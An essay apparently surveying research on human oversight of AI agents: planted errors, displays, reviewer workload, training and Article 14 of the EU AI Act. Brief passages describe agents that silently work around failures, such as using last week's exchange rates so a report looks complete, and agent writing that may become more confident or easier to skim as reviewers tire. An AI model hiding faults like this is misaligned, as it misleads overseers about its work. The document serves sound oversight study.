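Some software companies deliberately break parts of their own systems to test whether the backups work and the staff can restore service. Kalache's students learned similarly, by repairing systems he had broken. He bases his case for such exercises on experience, not on a measured improvement in diagnosis. A service can recover without anyone finding the cause, so a company that wants to know whether its drills improve diagnosis has to record whether each engineer identified the right cause and how long it took.

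Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them. If she misses one, her employer could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. The planted errors could also help her learn, if she is told which ones she missed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after this kind of feedback, but the study had no group without feedback, so part of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

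Planted errors could also make warnings more believable. In the earlier example of a very reliable agent, a monitor raised about 200 false flags and one real one. If the company added 20 planted errors and the monitor flagged them all, nearly one flag in ten would point to an error, planted or real. But Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An overseer who knows about the planted errors may lose less trust in the agent, but she may also learn to look only for the kinds of error her employer plants.

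A manager can learn little about one person from a handful of planted errors. Someone who catches 39% of silent defects on average could easily catch anywhere from one to seven out of ten, so a fall from five in March to three in April would be almost no evidence of a real decline. Somebody also has to remove every planted error before it reaches a customer.

### Displays

At Milford Haven, no single screen showed whether the amount entering the debutaniser matched the amount leaving it. An overview of an AI pipeline could show how many records enter and leave each step, where each figure in the final report came from, and which checks failed. But in the warehouse example, the row counts matched even though the units were wrong. To catch that kind of error, the overview would have to compare the result with something outside the pipeline, such as times that a person had worked out for ten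 deliveries from the original paperwork.

The Nordic project recommended helping operators get a clear "view of the whole", partly so that they could choose the right procedure. Bainbridge advised that operators should not have to switch between screens to notice trouble in another part of the plant or to collect the information for a single decision. She also warned that a display ideal for normal running may hide the start of a fault.

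A very good display may also limit how much operators learn about a process. Bainbridge raised this possibility because people remember information better when they have had to think about what it means, and such a display spares them that thinking. An employer could test for this by occasionally asking its overseers to diagnose a fault without the display.

She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Agents often do the opposite, because they work around problems. For example, an agent that can't reach the exchange-rate service might use last week's rates and produce a report that looks complete. If the agent stopped, the problem would be obvious, but the company would lose hours of work over what may be a trivial difference. A compromise is to let it continue and mark every figure that depends on the old rates. Like alarms, the marks need to be ranked by importance, or reviewers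 will soon ignore them.

Bainbridge argued that if a person has to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes one logical piece of work and then shows all its changes together.

Waiting for a reviewer's approval slows the agent down. If a task takes the agent 10 minutes and the review takes 20, the task takes 30 minutes instead of 10. The company could let the agent start another task while it waits, but then unreviewed work piles up.

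There is little evidence yet on whether such displays help people diagnose agents' failures. Ratings of usefulness, like those from the formaldehyde-plant experiments, can't show whether they do. In a proper test, two groups would diagnose the same failed runs, one with the new display and one without, and researchers would count how many people in each group named the right cause. Mitchell and colleagues did not test their own proposals and call on other researchers to evaluate them.

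### Who watches, and how much

An operator busy with the controls has little time to question the team's explanation. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants added a technical adviser to each shift, an engineer who assesses the state of the plant and leaves the controls to others. In a simulator study by Roth and colleagues, the technical adviser noticed that a crew was caught in a loop between two procedures.

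When an agent fails, a company could keep one engineer out of the repair work to write down what the team believes and ask what evidence would prove it wrong. The support for this practice comes from a few observed cases, not a controlled comparison. It also requires a second engineer on call, though several small teams could share one.

A colleague can help only if she knows what the others are thinking. The Nordic project found that communication could break down in complex situations, and Goodstein recommended that operators practise explaining their reasoning aloud. In Ohio in 2003, the operators had enough clues between them to see that the grid was in trouble, but did not put them together.

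Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long agent runs. These protect attention, which fades after about half an hour of uneventful watching. But each new overseer needs time to understand the run, as plant operators did before a shift, so a handover every half hour could mean that nobody understands it well. Where possible, it makes more sense to change overseers between runs than during one.

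Their list contains no limit on how many agents one person may supervise. Alarm guidance allows an operator about ten minutes per alarm, which suggests a way to estimate one. At that rate, if each agent raises two questions an hour that need real thought, three agents fill the hour and leave no time for reading traces. This estimate assumes that the questions arrive evenly, but agents that share a model or a database may all fail at once, just as one fault can set off many alarms. A sensible limit would therefore depend on how many failures a person could handle at once.

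Reviewers also need paid time to check the AI's work. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that buys an AI tool to resolve incidents faster and rewards its engineers for speed. Experienced engineers cross-check the tool's diagnoses and keep up their own understanding of the system, but nobody counts this as work. Because the engineers catch the tool's errors, managers think it is doing well. When an error gets through, the managers conclude that the engineer should have checked.

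Allspaw made up this scenario to illustrate a known pattern, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. It is believable, though, because a reviewer with a target of 40 approvals in an eight-hour day has at most 12 minutes for each change. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who fixed a silent defect spent nearly 11 minutes on a single short program.

### How much of the 2026 list has support

Mitchell and colleagues sort their proposals into six groups. The table sets each beside the closest evidence.

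| Group | Examples | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record your own view before seeing the agent's | Early research suggests that people may dislike designs that reduce overreliance |
| Design of decisions | Batch review, automatic checks before approval | Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of dangerous commands; its testers refused 13.6% |
| Monitoring | Watch for shrinking review times, plant errors | People spent longer on defects they fixed |
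| Training | Regular work without AI | Refreshers helped students on simulated plants |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Attention fades in vigilance experiments |
| Roles | Reviewers with the right expertise and no stake in approval | Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, beginners 17% |

None of this evidence shows that a measure preserves people's ability to diagnose failures over months of supervising agents. Anthropic's automatic check protects the system whether or not the user understands it, and may leave her with less to learn from. The vigilance experiments tested whether people notice a signal, but not whether they can explain it.

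The most promising way to keep engineers able to diagnose failures is to have them record their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's, because this makes them do reasoning they would otherwise skip. It need not delay repairs, since the agent can fix the fault immediately while the engineer works from the records. She can then compare her diagnosis with the agent's. Engineers would need to do this for only a sample of incidents.

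Monitoring has the clearest disadvantages. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer might use the data to judge people's performance. Reviewers who know that a short review counts against them can also leave the window open longer. Two of the monitoring proposals are new. One tracks whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

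The paper argues for using several measures together. An advantage of breaks, planted errors and separate roles is that they don't rely on a reviewer noticing that she is tired.

### Licences and Article 14

In some industries, regulators require operators to keep practising. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each retraining cycle, which lasts up to two years. To keep a licence active, an operator must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who misses this minimum must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming normal duties.

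After the 2003 blackout, NERC recommended that grid operators receive at least five days of emergency training and drills a year, using realistic simulations. It has required operators renewing a certificate to complete 140 to 200 hours of training every three years, depending on their role, including at least 30 hours of simulation. Aviation and shipping also have well-established refresher training, but according to *What should I do now?*, the chemical industry has no comparable standard.

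Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The maker must design the system so that its overseers can watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

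The Act does not require a set number of hours, an examination or a minimum amount of hands-on work. An overseer could therefore be competent when appointed and lose the skill later without failing any test, whereas a nuclear operator must show every year that she can still do the job. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise such rules for listing what overseers must be able to do with little attention to whether they realistically can. Many agents that write software or analyse data also fall outside the Act's high-risk category.

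The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

A licence does not guarantee good diagnosis. All the crews in the study by Roth and colleagues were licensed, and a third of those facing the leaking relief valve did not find it. The nuclear rules do ensure that operators keep practising, even when the plant runs well and a manager would like to save money on training.

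### The cost of practice

Companies automate largely to save labour, and practice uses up some of that saving, though usually only a small share. Suppose a company needed ten engineers to handle incidents before it used agents, and now needs two. If both spend a tenth of their time practising, that takes a fifth of one job, or 2.5% of the eight jobs saved.

Simulators are a bigger problem, because a simulator costs the same however many people use it. Shepherd observed that companies rarely bought more than one and engineers wanted it for other purposes, so each trainee got little time on it. He recommended teaching fault-finding on a cheaper training device first and saving the full simulator for trainees who had already learned the method. Hands-on work in the live system can also be expensive if the engineer is much slower than the agent. Practising on recorded incidents avoids most of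 both costs.

The objection is stronger where failures are rare. If two overseers each train for 40 hours a year and a serious failure happens once in five years, the company pays for 400 hours of practice per failure. A payment company might recover that cost by shortening one outage by an hour. A furniture shop that can restore yesterday's backup probably would not, and it could hire a specialist when it needed one.

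Bainbridge drew a different conclusion from the same trend. When operators rarely have to intervene, all their practice has to come from training. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training."

Her argument explains why the need for training grows as automation improves, but it doesn't show that the training is always worth the money, because the cost of training per failure grows too. If the agents improve until a serious failure happens only once in ten years, the same two overseers will have trained for 800 hours before it happens. That training is well worth the money for a company that can't tolerate the failure and can't make the system safe without finding the cause. Such a company should include the training in the cost of the automation when estimating its savings.
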